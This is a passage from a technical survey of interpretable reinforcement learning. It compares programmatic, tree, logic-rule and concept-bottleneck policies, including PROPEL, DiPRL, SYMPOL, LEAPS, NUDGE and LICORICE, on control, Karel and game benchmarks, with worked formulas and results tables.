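where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β is their systematic error, and ε is the error in fitting the program. The errors do not build up from round to round. However, the proof assumes that the cost is convex, which means that averaging two policies never costs more than the average of their costs. Driving often violates this. Passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right may both be cheap, but the average of the two steers into it.

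The main experiment used the TORCS racing simulator, with 25 runs on each track. The network was trained with DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. Each cell gives the median lap time in seconds and the share of runs that crashed. A dash means more than half the runs crashed.

| Track | Hand-written start | Network | Program search | PROPEL program | VIPER | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
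| G-Track | 313 / 0% | 79 / 24% | 108 / 24% | 94 / 4% | 84 / 24% | 78 / 4% |
| E-Road | 323 / 0% | 90 / 28% | 127 / 28% | 119 / 4% | 88 / 28% | 79 / 4% |
| Aalborg | 244 / 0% | 101 / 40% | 163 / 40% | 147 / 12% | 111 / 40% | 110 / 16% |
| Ruudskogen | 340 / 0% | – / 68% | – / 68% | 125 / 16% | – / 68% | 119 / 24% |
| Alpine-2 | 403 / 0% | – / 92% | – / 92% | 257 / 16% | – / 92% | 236 / 36% |

The copied programs and trees crashed exactly as often as the network, presumably because they copied its failures. PROPEL crashed less and was faster than its imitation-only counterpart on every track, but it also started from a better controller, which was slow but never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from DDPG networks instead, it failed on several tracks, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from alternating between the two steps.

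The PROPEL programs also transferred better than the networks to tracks they weren't trained on. They usually finished in 10 of the 20 pairings of different training and test tracks, while the networks usually finished in two.

### Every program in one tree

PROPEL still imitates a network, although it trains that network itself. Qiu and Zhu's method, π-PRL, uses no network in the policy search. It combines all the programs that the grammar allows, up to a set depth, into one large formula that gradient steps can adjust.

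It first makes the tests smooth. A program of the form "if B then C else E" outputs

σ(B)·C + (1 − σ(B))·E

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If B = 2, then σ(B) is about 0.88, and the output is 88% of C's action plus 12% of E's. A small change in B now changes the action slightly instead of leaving it the same or reversing it.

The structure becomes smooth in a similar way. Wherever the grammar offers a choice, such as ending the program or adding another test, the tree keeps both options and gives each a weight. Its output is the weighted average of all the programs it contains. Training then proceeds as follows:

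1. Keep the weights on the options fixed and adjust the numbers inside the programs to raise the return.
2. Keep those numbers fixed and adjust the weights on the options.
3. Repeat both steps until the return stops improving.
4. Working from the top of the tree, keep the option with the largest weight at each choice and discard the others.
5. Train the numbers in the remaining program a little longer.

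Qiu and Zhu tested the method on four simulated robot tasks. The table gives the robot's final distance from its goal as a fraction of the starting distance, so lower is better. The neural policy and the programs in the fourth column combine pretrained skills, such as walking left or jumping. The programs in the last column use only weighted sums of the state's features.

| Task | Neural policy | Program copied from it | π-PRL with skills | π-PRL without skills |
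|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Cross Maze | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Ant Random Goal | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Half Cheetah Hurdle | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Pusher | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The third and fourth columns support the argument against copying. In the last column, programs learned from reward without the pretrained skills did worse than the copied ones on three of the four tasks, so learning from reward was not enough by itself.

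The finished programs need careful reading because their "if" tests stay smooth, so control passes gradually from one branch to another. The program for Ant Cross Maze, for example, has three branches, dominated by the skills for walking up, left and right. For one goal position, the robot curves up and to the right instead of making the sharper turn a reader would expect from a hard switch.

### Settling the structure before choosing it

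Discarding options in step 4 can destroy what the tree has learned. Hu and colleagues show this in Ant RandomGoal, where a four-legged robot walks to a random point in a circular arena. When π-PRL chose a single program halfway through training, the robot's average final distance from the goal rose from 1.84 to 3.05. The second half of training reduced it only to 2.35. They conclude that the remaining program had lost too many branches to represent a good policy, however its numbers were adjusted.

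Their method, DiPRL, which produced the one-line CartPole program in the first section, uses the same kind of tree. Its policy is

π(a | s) = Σ P(ζ) · π_ζ(a | s)

where the sum covers every program structure ζ in the tree. P(ζ) is the probability of that structure and is the same in every state. π_ζ(a | s) is the structure's contribution to the probability of action a in state s. It multiplies the smooth results of the tests by the probability of a under the action rule that they lead to.

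Choosing one program means setting the largest P(ζ) to 1 and the rest to 0. DiPRL makes this a small change by penalising the entropy of the structure during training:

H = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

The entropy H is zero when one structure has all the probability and highest when all structures are equally likely. Training maximises the return minus α(H − H̄), where H̄ is a small target. The weight α rises while the entropy is above the target and falls when it is below, which lets training explore different structures early on. In the DoorKey gridworld, a target of zero settled the structure too soon and gave a return of 0.61. The chosen target, a tenth of the maximum entropy, gave 0.95.

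The entropy limits how much probability the final choice can discard. If p is the probability of the most likely structure, the discarded probability is m = 1 − p. Entropy is the average of −log P(ζ), and no structure has a value below −log p, so H is at least −log p. It follows that

m ≤ 1 − e^(−H) ≤ H

For example, suppose two structures have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Choosing the more likely one discards a probability of 0.1. The entropy is about 0.33, and the tighter limit in the middle is about 0.28. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the discarded probability falls to 0.01 and the entropy to about 0.06.

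The choice changes the return by at most Δm/(1 − γ), where m is the discarded probability and Δ is the largest difference in value between what the choice discards and what it keeps. With γ = 0.99, discarding a probability of 0.1 could lower the return by up to 10Δ, since the loss can recur at every step. The guarantee is useful only when the entropy is very low. DiPRL achieved this, with final entropies of 0 to 0.024 after normalising for the number of structures, while π-PRL's reached 0.86.

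The limit also leaves out any loss from replacing smooth tests with hard thresholds, as Hu and colleagues did in their final programs. On HalfCheetah Hurdle, π-PRL's entropy was already 0.004 before the choice, yet its reward fell from 250 to −849. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the thresholds. Qiu and Zhu reported that their programs recovered after extraction, perhaps partly because they kept the tests smooth.

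The next table gives the final distance from the goal in the continuous tasks, averaged over three runs and not scaled by the starting distance.

| Task | π-PRL before choosing | After choosing | After more training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Pusher2D | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Ant RandomGoal | 1.84 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 0.99 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 2.79 | 6.29 | 4.43 | 1.76 |

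DiPRL came closest to the goal on all four tasks, though there were only three runs and the results varied widely. On Ant RandomGoal, the standard deviation was 0.83 for DiPRL and 1.05 for π-PRL.

The tasks with a fixed set of actions allow a comparison between learning from reward and copying a network. VIPER copied the PPO network in the first column. Higher returns are better.

| Task | PPO network | VIPER | π-PRL | DiPRL |
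|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −63 | −68 | −89 | −80 |
| MountainCar | −99 | −97 | −172 | −111 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Lunar Lander | 283 | 164 | 257 | 260 |

Copying did better on Acrobot and MountainCar, and learning from reward did better on DoorKey and Lunar Lander. This may be partly because VIPER's trees test one feature at a time, while DiPRL's programs test weighted sums. Engelhardt and colleagues solved Lunar Lander with a copied tree that also tested weighted sums and had only two levels.

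### Networks small enough to translate

Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, avoid conversion losses by training a network that is small enough to rewrite exactly as an oblique tree. One of their examples has two inputs and three hidden neurons:

```
n1 = -2.7*x1 - 0.8*x2 - 0.4
n2 =  0.2*x1 + 2.0*x2 + 0.6
n3 =  1.0*x1 - 0.1*x2 + 1.2

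output = -2.0*max(0, n1) - 2.4*max(0, n2) + 1.2*max(0, n3) + 1.4
```

For x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.5, the three sums are −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75, so only the third neuron is active. The output reduces to 1.2·n3 + 1.4, or 1.2·x1 − 0.12·x2 + 2.84 in terms of the inputs, which equals 3.5 here. The tree tests the three sums in order, and the path "no, no, yes" ends at this formula.

Only the actor needs to be small; the critic can be a large network because nobody has to read it. Training also takes much less computation than in π-PRL. Each extra neuron adds a level to the tree but only a little computation, whereas in π-PRL computation grows exponentially with depth.

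A single hidden neuron was enough for the continuous version of MountainCar. The simplified policy accelerates left when the car is moving left, and right otherwise. It earned an average reward of 92.2, above the 90 needed to solve the task.

With six neurons, the trees outscored VIPER's on all eight control tasks in the main comparison. π-PRL and a version of VIPER with weighted sums in its leaves each did better than these trees on three of the tasks. With 32 neurons, the return on HalfCheetah rose from 7,741 to 11,428, above π-PRL's 10,773. But the agent then used about 2,000 different combinations of active neurons, each with its own formula, so no one could read the whole translation, though it is still exact.

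### Ordinary trees trained by gradient

A tree that tests one feature at a time is easier to read but harder to train. Marton, Grams and colleagues train such trees with SYMPOL, a method described in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). Every node stores a score and a threshold for each feature. When the agent acts, each node tests only its highest-scoring feature against that feature's threshold and gives a hard yes or no. Training treats these hard choices as if they were smooth when calculating how to change the scores and thresholds. The agent therefore acts through a tree with hard, single-feature tests throughout training, and the tree needs no conversion afterward.

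This makes training unstable, because changing the test at the top can send most states down different paths. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more experience before each update as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount.

Marton and colleagues compared it with trees copied from a network and with "soft" trees, which blend their branches during training and become ordinary trees afterwards. To copy the network, they used a simplified form of VIPER. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that this simplified form performs similarly to VIPER for small trees.

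| Task | SYMPOL | Copied tree, depth 5 | Copied tree, depth 8 | Converted soft tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −205 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | −221 | 241 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 | 97 | 96 | −10 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −1,343 | −191 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, compared with 60 and 292 for the two sizes of copied tree. They clearly outperformed the copied trees on Pendulum but fell far short of the network on Lunar Lander. DiPRL, which tests weighted sums of features, scored 260 on Lunar Lander, so SYMPOL's restriction to testing single features is a likely cause of its shortfall there.

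In one case study, reading SYMPOL's tree revealed that it had no rule for finding the goal, even though the agent solved the task consistently. The task was DistShift, a gridworld with lava, and the goal was always in the top right corner during training. The agent had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree had rules for identifying the goal and walking to it.

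### Searching without gradients

Gradient steps are not the only option if the programs are small. ProRL, the job-scheduling method in *Scheduling That Speaks*, makes random changes to a program and keeps those that help. Each job is a series of operations on particular machines, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a random program.
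2. Create several variants by replacing a random part of it.
3. Tune the numbers in each variant with Bayesian optimisation, which estimates how the result depends on the numbers and uses this estimate to decide which values to try next.
4. Keep the best program, whether it is a variant or the original, and return to step 2.

The grammar contains more expert knowledge than those above. Its tests combine five concepts, such as the share of machines that are free, and its actions are five scheduling rules that factories already use. One of the resulting programs reads:

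```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    most work remaining first
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    fewest operations remaining first
else:
    shortest operation first
```

AM is the share of free machines, and AO is the share of available operations. The other three concepts measure how evenly work is spread across machines (LD), how evenly the remaining time is spread across jobs (JD), and how balanced the shortest remaining operations are (ST). A reader can see that the program is less likely to choose the job with the most work left when more machines are free.

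The table shows the percentage by which the schedules took longer than the best known ones. TA and DMU are standard sets of scheduling problems, and CP-SAT is a conventional solver that had an hour to solve each problem.

| Problems (jobs × machines) | Best single rule | Network that picks rules | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA 15 × 15 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 9.1 | 0.02 |
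| TA 50 × 20 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 11.9 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| TA 100 × 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| DMU 50 × 20 | 24.1 | 21.2 | 19.6 | 14.4 | 4.8 |

ProRL beat the network with a hundredth as many training episodes. The reward arrives only when the whole schedule is complete, which makes it hard for a critic to judge individual decisions. ProRL avoids this by scoring each program on the finished schedule. However, it trained a new program for each problem, so the results do not show that one program would work for next week's orders.

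### The case for keeping the oracle

The argument against copying compares the closest imitation with the best program in the grammar, but no training method is guaranteed to find that program, and the one it finds can fall far short. DTSemNets, for example, trains oblique trees directly from reward. In Hu and colleagues' tests, it scored 258 on Lunar Lander but averaged only 327 on CartPole, almost the minimum on MountainCar and zero on DoorKey. A network's actions can guide the search on such tasks when the reward alone does not.

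Policies learned from reward alone can also perform worse after conversion to a readable form. The soft trees in Marton and colleagues' experiments scored −310 on Pendulum before conversion and −1,343 afterwards, a loss nearly as large as that from copying the network into a tree of depth 5. They measured such losses with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two average scores by the scores' typical spread. Values above 0.8 count as large. The value was 3.1 for the soft trees, 2.5 to 3.4 for the copied trees, and about zero for SYMPOL. Learning without an oracle therefore avoids this loss only if the agent acts through the final tree or program throughout training, or if the translation is exact.

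Program size is a further limit. The experiments capped the depth at six for π-PRL and DiPRL, seven for SYMPOL and four for ProRL. *Scheduling That Speaks* proves that deeper programs can come closer to the best possible policy, assuming every test shrinks the regions of states by a fixed proportion, but it also says that large programs are hard to understand. A copied tree must also be small if people are to read it, so the size limit favours copying only when the tree has another purpose, such as verification. Neither Orfanos and Lelis nor Hu and colleagues tested whether people could follow their programs.

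The third step of the argument also assumes that the engineer wants a good controller. An investigator who has to explain why a network crashed on a bend cares more about a program's agreement with the network than about its return, so a PROPEL program that takes the same bend safely does not help.

A readable policy learned from reward can still suggest weaknesses to test for in other policies. In DistShift, the tree exposed a weakness in the training task, which always put the goal in one corner, so any agent trained on it might fail when the goal moved. Confirming this for other policies required running them with the goal in a different place. Marton and colleagues found that opaque policies failed in the same way as the tree.

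## Hand-designed languages, predicates and concepts

The generic "if" and "else" grammars in the previous section cannot express loops that repeat an action until something changes, or relations between two objects. A person can add these abilities by supplying commands, predicates or concepts. This vocabulary limits both what the agent can learn and what an explanation can mention, because a policy built only from these terms cannot act on a distinction they leave out.

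### A robot with five actions and five perceptions

Karel the Robot is a grid world that Richard Pattis designed for teaching programming. A robot moves among walls and handles objects called markers. The robot's domain-specific language has five actions (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, pick up a marker) and five perceptions (whether the square ahead, to the left or to the right is clear, and whether the robot's square has markers or has none). Programs combine these with "if", "else", "while", "not" and "repeat". The version used in research has no variables and no way to define new functions.

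Here is a short program in a simplified notation:

```
while frontIsClear:
    if markersPresent:
        putMarker
    move
```

The robot walks to the wall and adds a marker to every square on the way that already has one. A reader can also find a fault in the program, which ends its loop as soon as the robot reaches the wall and so never checks the last square.

A decision tree whose only inputs are the five perceptions could not do this. The way ahead is clear and a marker is present both before and after the robot puts one down, so a tree would choose the same action again and put down markers forever. The program moves on because it resumes from the line where it stopped, which gives it a simple memory.

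The perceptions cover only the robot's own square and three of its neighbours, so a program cannot test whether a marker lies two squares ahead without moving the robot there. Someone also has to build the perceptions, which is easy in a simulated grid but can be difficult for a physical robot with a camera.

### Searching a learned space of programs

Changing one word can ruin a Karel program, and most random combinations of words achieve nothing. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, developed LEAPS to make the search smoother. It places programs in a continuous space where neighbours should behave alike, and then searches that space:

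1. Generate 50,000 random programs from the grammar, without reference to any task, and use 35,000 of them for training.
2. Train an encoder network that turns a program into a vector (a list of numbers) and a decoder network that turns the vector back into a program.
3. During this training, also penalise differences in behaviour between the original program and the decoded one.
4. For a given task, draw a batch of vectors, decode them and run the resulting programs.
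5. Shift the sampling towards the vectors whose programs earned the highest returns, and go back to step 4.

To compare the behaviour of two programs, LEAPS runs both from the same grid and calculates

match = (actions that agree before the first difference) / (length of the longer run)

For example, if one program moves twice, turns left and picks up a marker, while the other moves twice, turns right and picks up a marker, the match is 2/4. The final actions agree but do not count, because by then the robots face different ways. The programs "repeat move twice" and "move, move" match perfectly despite their different wording.

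Trivedi and colleagues tested how well LEAPS's search could reproduce the behaviour of programs it had not seen, with a maximum score of 1.1. LEAPS averaged 0.84, or 0.67 when its training compared only the programs' text. A network that learned to write programs directly from reward scored 0.56.

The random programs used to train LEAPS limit what it can write. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs*, trained it on programs of up to 40 words and symbols. Its score for reproducing a target program fell from 0.59 at length 25 to 0.13 at length 100.

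HPRL chains several short programs together. A neural network, the meta-policy, takes the grid as input and outputs a vector, which the decoder turns into a program. The robot runs this program for up to 100 actions, and then the meta-policy uses the new grid to select the next program. Each program gets its own reward, so training can reinforce the parts of the chain that helped. On the targets of length 100, HPRL scored 0.26, which is twice LEAPS's score but still low.

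HPRL's output is a chain of programs chosen during a particular run, although it looks like one long program. The meta-policy chooses each program based on the current grid, so a different starting grid can lead to a different chain. A reader can follow each program but not the reasons for choosing it, because the meta-policy is a neural network.

### Searching the programs themselves

Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, asked whether the learned space was necessary. They used hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods, directly on the programs:

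1. Generate a random program from the grammar.
2. Create up to 250 variants, each time deleting a random part and filling the gap with new code from the grammar.
3. Run the variants from 16 starting grids and keep the best one if it beats the current program.
4. Repeat until no variant is better, then restart from a new random program if any of the budget of one million program evaluations remains.

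The table compares average returns, where 1 is the maximum. The network in the third column takes the whole grid as input. VIPER, from an earlier section, fits a tree that copies a network. A dash means the papers report no result.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Network | VIPER | LEAPS | HPRL | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | Climb stairs to a marker | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
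| FourCorner | Put a marker in each corner | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | Add markers where there are some already | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | Find a marker in a maze | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | Collect markers along the walls of a house | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | Collect a marker from every square | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
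| DoorKey | Pick up a marker to open a second room, then reach a goal | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | Cover the grid without revisiting a square | – | – | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | Put exactly one marker on every square | – | – | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Snake | Move around without hitting a growing obstacle | – | – | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

Hill climbing matched or beat both methods on every task. Its scores may be slightly too high, because they appear to come from the same 16 grids that guided the search, but this is unlikely to explain gaps as large as the one on Snake.

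The learned space causes trouble on DoorKey, where picking up the marker earns 0.5 and reaching the goal earns another 0.5. LEAPS and HPRL both stopped at 0.5, although Carvalho and colleagues found that the learned space contains better programs. They also measured how similarly neighbouring programs behave and got similar results for the learned space and the space of programs themselves, so smoothness does not explain the difference. When they started hill climbing from 10,000 random points in each space, it was less likely to get stuck in the program space.

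Much of the credit for these scores therefore belongs to the language rather than the learned space. Hill climbing still relied on the Karel grammar, size limits and hand-set probabilities, such as a 50% chance that an action is "move". Carvalho and colleagues took these settings from LEAPS. Language models can also write Karel programs using the same commands, as the next section describes.

The language also helps programs work in larger worlds. Trivedi and colleagues enlarged the StairClimber and Maze grids to 100 by 100. The programs LEAPS found on small grids still scored 1.00 on both tasks, while VIPER's trees scored 0.00 and 0.10. A loop that runs until the robot reaches a marker does not depend on grid size.

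People can also repair these programs. Non-expert participants edited imperfect LEAPS programs for three tasks, raising the average reward by 97% with three edits and by 125% with five. The paper's acknowledgements thank three participants, so the result shows that such repairs are possible but is not a reliable estimate of the gain.

### Weighted rules about objects

Karel's perceptions describe single squares. Many games depend on relations between objects, such as whether a key is to the right of the player, and predicates can express these directly. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, use them in NUDGE, the rule-based agent mentioned in the first section. In GetOut, a game where the player has to fetch a key, reach a door and avoid an enemy, one of its rules reads:

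```
go right  if  the player does not have the key
          and the key is to the right of the player
```

NUDGE needs a list of predicates, a way to detect the objects on the screen and, for its rule search, a trained neural network policy. It builds a policy as follows:

1. Turn each state into facts with probabilities, such as 0.3 for "the enemy is close to the player".
2. Start with a very general rule for each action, and create new rules by adding one condition at a time.
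3. Score each new rule by how well its actions agree with the network's, and extend only the best ones.
4. Give the remaining rules random weights, and adjust the weights by reinforcement learning to raise the return.

To compute the score in step 3, NUDGE multiplies the two policies' probabilities for each action and adds the products. If the network gives "jump" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, and the rule gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. NUDGE sums this agreement over many states and divides by how often the rule's conditions hold, so that a vague rule does not score highly just because it applies in almost every state.

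This guidance keeps the policies small. In two of the games, NUDGE used six and eight rules, while a version that accepted every candidate rule used 30 and 40 and performed worse. Performance also depends on the rules' weights. In Loot, where the player opens chests with matching keys, NUDGE scored 5.66, but the same rules with equal weights scored 0.51, about the same as random play. A person who reads the rules without their weights would miss much of the policy.

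Delfosse and colleagues then changed the games without retraining the agents:

| Change | Random play | Network | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Fishes: eat green fish and avoid red ones, instead of judging by size | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |
| GetOut: a larger world with five enemies | −22.5 | −20.9 | 3.6 |
| Loot: chests in different colours | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |

In 3Fishes, the researchers replaced the predicate "is bigger" with "has the same colour" in NUDGE's rules but gave the network no comparable help. This row therefore shows how easy the rules are to edit, not how well they adapt by themselves. The other two rows are a fairer test because NUDGE's rules stayed the same. The rules still worked because "close to an enemy" means the same thing with one enemy or five.

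NUDGE can also show which facts most affected an action. In one GetOut state, it moved right mainly because the player lacked the key and the key was to the right. The same analysis of a neural network gave high scores to the speed of the key and the vertical speed of the enemy. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that NUDGE gives better explanations. But the network may have relied on these irrelevant features, in which case the explanation accurately described a flawed policy.

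The Atari results depend more on human input. NUDGE beat a deep Q-network on Asterix and matched it on Freeway, but experts supplied the rules for both games, and training only set the rules' weights. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that NUDGE can approximate a network only if its predicates are expressive enough.

### Rules from recordings and how to measure them

NUDGE's rules control the agent, but inductive logic programming can also be used to look for rules that explain an agent's recorded behaviour. Given examples and background knowledge, it searches for rules that reproduce the examples. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* uses a version based on answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver works out which facts follow from a set of rules.

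Each recorded step becomes one example, with its state described by the predicates. The rules must imply the action the agent took and none of the other actions. A program called ILASP then looks for the shortest rules that fit the examples. The paper proposes several measures for judging these rules, including how closely they match the agent and what role each feature plays.

The activation rate measures how often the rules account for an action that the agent took:

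activation rate of action a = (steps where the agent took a and the rules gave a) / (steps where the agent took a)

Feature coverage is the share of the conditions in the rules that use a given feature:

coverage of feature f = (conditions that use f) / (all conditions)

The activation rate ignores false alarms. Suppose an agent loads a shelf in 10 of 100 steps, and the rules give "load" in 8 of those steps and in 40 others. The activation rate is 80%, although the rules are right in only 8 of the 48 steps where they give "load". Rules that gave every action in every state would score 100%, so a high rate is convincing only if the rules also produce few false alarms.

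Intersection is the simpler of the two test cases discussed here. A car must cross a junction among up to 14 other vehicles by slowing down, keeping its speed or speeding up. The predicates describe another vehicle's distance, whether it is crossing, and whether it is in front of the car or in the same lane. In the rules, the car's speed depends mainly on its distance from crossing vehicles. The rules' activation rate was high for slowing down and speeding up but lower for keeping speed, probably because the car keeps its speed in many unrelated situations. Feature coverage was highest for distance and crossing, while the predicates for "in front" and "same lane" hardly appeared. The paper describes the agent as a deep Q-network in one place and a simple tabular learner in another, so these results may not all concern the same agent.

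RWARE is a simulated warehouse where two robots bring requested shelves to delivery points. Three of the ten rules learned for one robot say, in plain English:

```
forward  if carrying nothing
         and a requested shelf is at most 1 cell north
right    if carrying a requested shelf
         and a delivery point is at least 1 cell east
load     if carrying nothing
         and requested shelves are 0 cells east and 0 cells south
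```

A distance of zero presumably means that the robot is in the shelf's cell, so readers need to know how the predicates encode positions to understand the rule.

Apart from limits on distance, the ten rules contain 24 conditions. Ten (42%) concern what the robot is carrying, eight (33%) concern requested shelves, three (12.5%) concern the other robot and three (12.5%) concern delivery points. These percentages are the features' coverage. Coverage doesn't measure a condition's effect, so a condition in a rule that almost never applies counts as much as any other. As a check, the researchers changed the values in one predicate at a time and measured how far the activation rate fell. What the robot carries and where the requested shelves are again mattered most.

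During training, the overall activation rate in RWARE rose from about 8% to almost 30%. The rules therefore fitted the trained robots better than the untrained ones, but still did not account for most of the trained robots' actions. The rate rose clearly for loading and stayed roughly constant for movement. The paper's explanation for the difference is that movements can replace one another, since three left turns equal one right turn, while nothing can replace loading. When the researchers applied the rules to larger warehouses, the rate for loading stayed high and the rates for movement dropped.

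The vocabulary may be another reason for the poor fit. No predicate gives the direction a robot is facing. If "north" and "east" are fixed directions that don't turn with the robot, no rule can determine whether driving forward will bring it closer to the shelf, and better rule learning would not help until someone added the missing predicate.

### Concepts between the state and the action

Rules can use a fact only if something detects it. When the agent sees only images, a concept bottleneck can learn to do this. It divides the policy into two parts:

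action = f( g(state) )

The first part, g, predicts the concepts from the image, such as the angle of the pole in CartPole or whether a door is open. The second part, f, chooses an action using only these predictions. In the robot game of Zabounidis and colleagues, both parts learn together by minimising

L = L_RL + λ · L_C

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, L_C measures the errors in the predicted concepts, and λ sets how much these errors count. For a quantity such as an angle, L_C is typically the squared error. If λ is too small, the network may use the slot labelled "angle" to carry some other information that helps it earn reward.

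A reader can inspect the predicted concepts and correct them. In the DoorKey gridworld, changing only the concept for whether the door is open changed the agent's action. But the part that predicts the concepts and the part that chooses actions from them are usually both neural networks, so the reader can see which concepts the policy used but not how it combined them.

Training g together with the policy requires a correct label for every concept in every state the agent visits. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, found that this took between 1 million and 15 million labelled states per task, far too many for people to provide. Their method, LICORICE, asks for labels only where they are likely to be useful:

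1. Run the current policy and keep a random selection of the states it visits, because consecutive images are nearly identical.
2. Train several concept predictors on the labels collected so far, and request new labels for the states where their predictions differ most.
3. Train g on all the labels, then freeze it and train f by reinforcement learning.
4. Go back to step 1 with the improved policy, which will reach new kinds of states.

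For categorical concepts, the disagreement in step 2 is one minus the share of predictors that give the most common answer. If three of five predictors classify a door as open and two as closed, the disagreement is 0.4.

The next table compares the number of labelled states. In the main experiments, the labels came from the games' code or memory, which stood in for a person who never makes mistakes. With these labels, LICORICE earned nearly the maximum reward on all five tasks. The last column shows the share of that reward it earned when GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that can read images, supplied the labels.

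| Task | Labels without a limit | Labels with LICORICE | Reward with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole from images | 4 million | 500 | under 25% |
| DoorKey | 4 million | 300 | 83% |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 1 million | 300 | 88% |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | under 25% |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | under 25% |

GPT-4o handled simple gridworlds but not speeds or exact positions. In Boxing and Pong, more than 80% of its labels were wrong. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do. People would also make some mistakes, which the main experiments leave out.

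Concepts can reveal that an agent plays well for the wrong reason. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, found that a Pong agent relied on the opponent's paddle. INTERPRETER's Pong program, described in an earlier section, had the same weakness, which stays hidden as long as the opponent follows the ball. A person could discover it because the concepts described the ball and the opponent separately. Leaving the opponent's position out of the concepts prevents the agent from relying on it.

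### Which concepts to supply

Leaving out a concept may remove a bad reason, but it may also remove information that the agent needs. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, call a concept decision-relevant if the agent would confuse states that require different actions without it. They measure how much two states differ by

D(s, s′) = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

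taken over all actions a. The error ε of a set of concepts is the largest such difference between two states that the concepts cannot tell apart.

One of their examples has four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it earns 1 point per step in states 1 and 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, which fits their figures, staying in a rewarding state forever is worth 10. Suppose the agent may use only one concept:

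- "The number is even" lets the agent stay in odd states and move away from even ones. The average return is 9.5, the best possible, and ε is 0.
- "The number is divisible by 3" makes states 1, 2 and 4 look the same. The agent has to keep moving in order to leave states 2 and 4, so it also leaves state 1, where it should stay. The average return is 9.1. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2 if the agent acts well afterwards, so ε is 1.9.

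Raman and colleagues prove that the loss of return is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². For the second concept this bound is 380, although no policy in the example can earn more than 10. The bound is a reason to prefer concepts with a small error, but it does not predict the actual loss.

The DRS algorithm takes a list of candidate concepts and selects a fixed number of them, so that states with the same values for the selected concepts have similar Q-values. It therefore needs a trained policy and its value estimates as well as the candidates. The experiments selected a quarter of the candidates in each task, for example 3 of 12 in CartPole. When the agent received the correct value of every selected concept, it earned more reward with DRS than with the best simple alternative: 159% more in CartPole, 44% more in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% more in a gridworld and 5% more in Boxing. DRS did poorly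 in Pong under this condition, but performed well there when a network had to predict the concepts from images.

Well-chosen concepts also made corrections more useful. The researchers deliberately used weak policies and predictors, then corrected half of the concepts. After these corrections, the gridworld agent with DRS's concepts earned 87% more reward than any alternative. But DRS can only choose from candidates that a person or a language model has listed. If none of them describes the ball's speed, DRS cannot reveal that speed is missing.

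### Fixed sentences for moves in a board game

Concepts can also be used only to explain the agent, not to control it. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) calls for concepts that relate to the task's goal and apply in many states. In chess, "the king is safe" would qualify, but "the knight is on A4" would not, because it does not show how a move helps to win.

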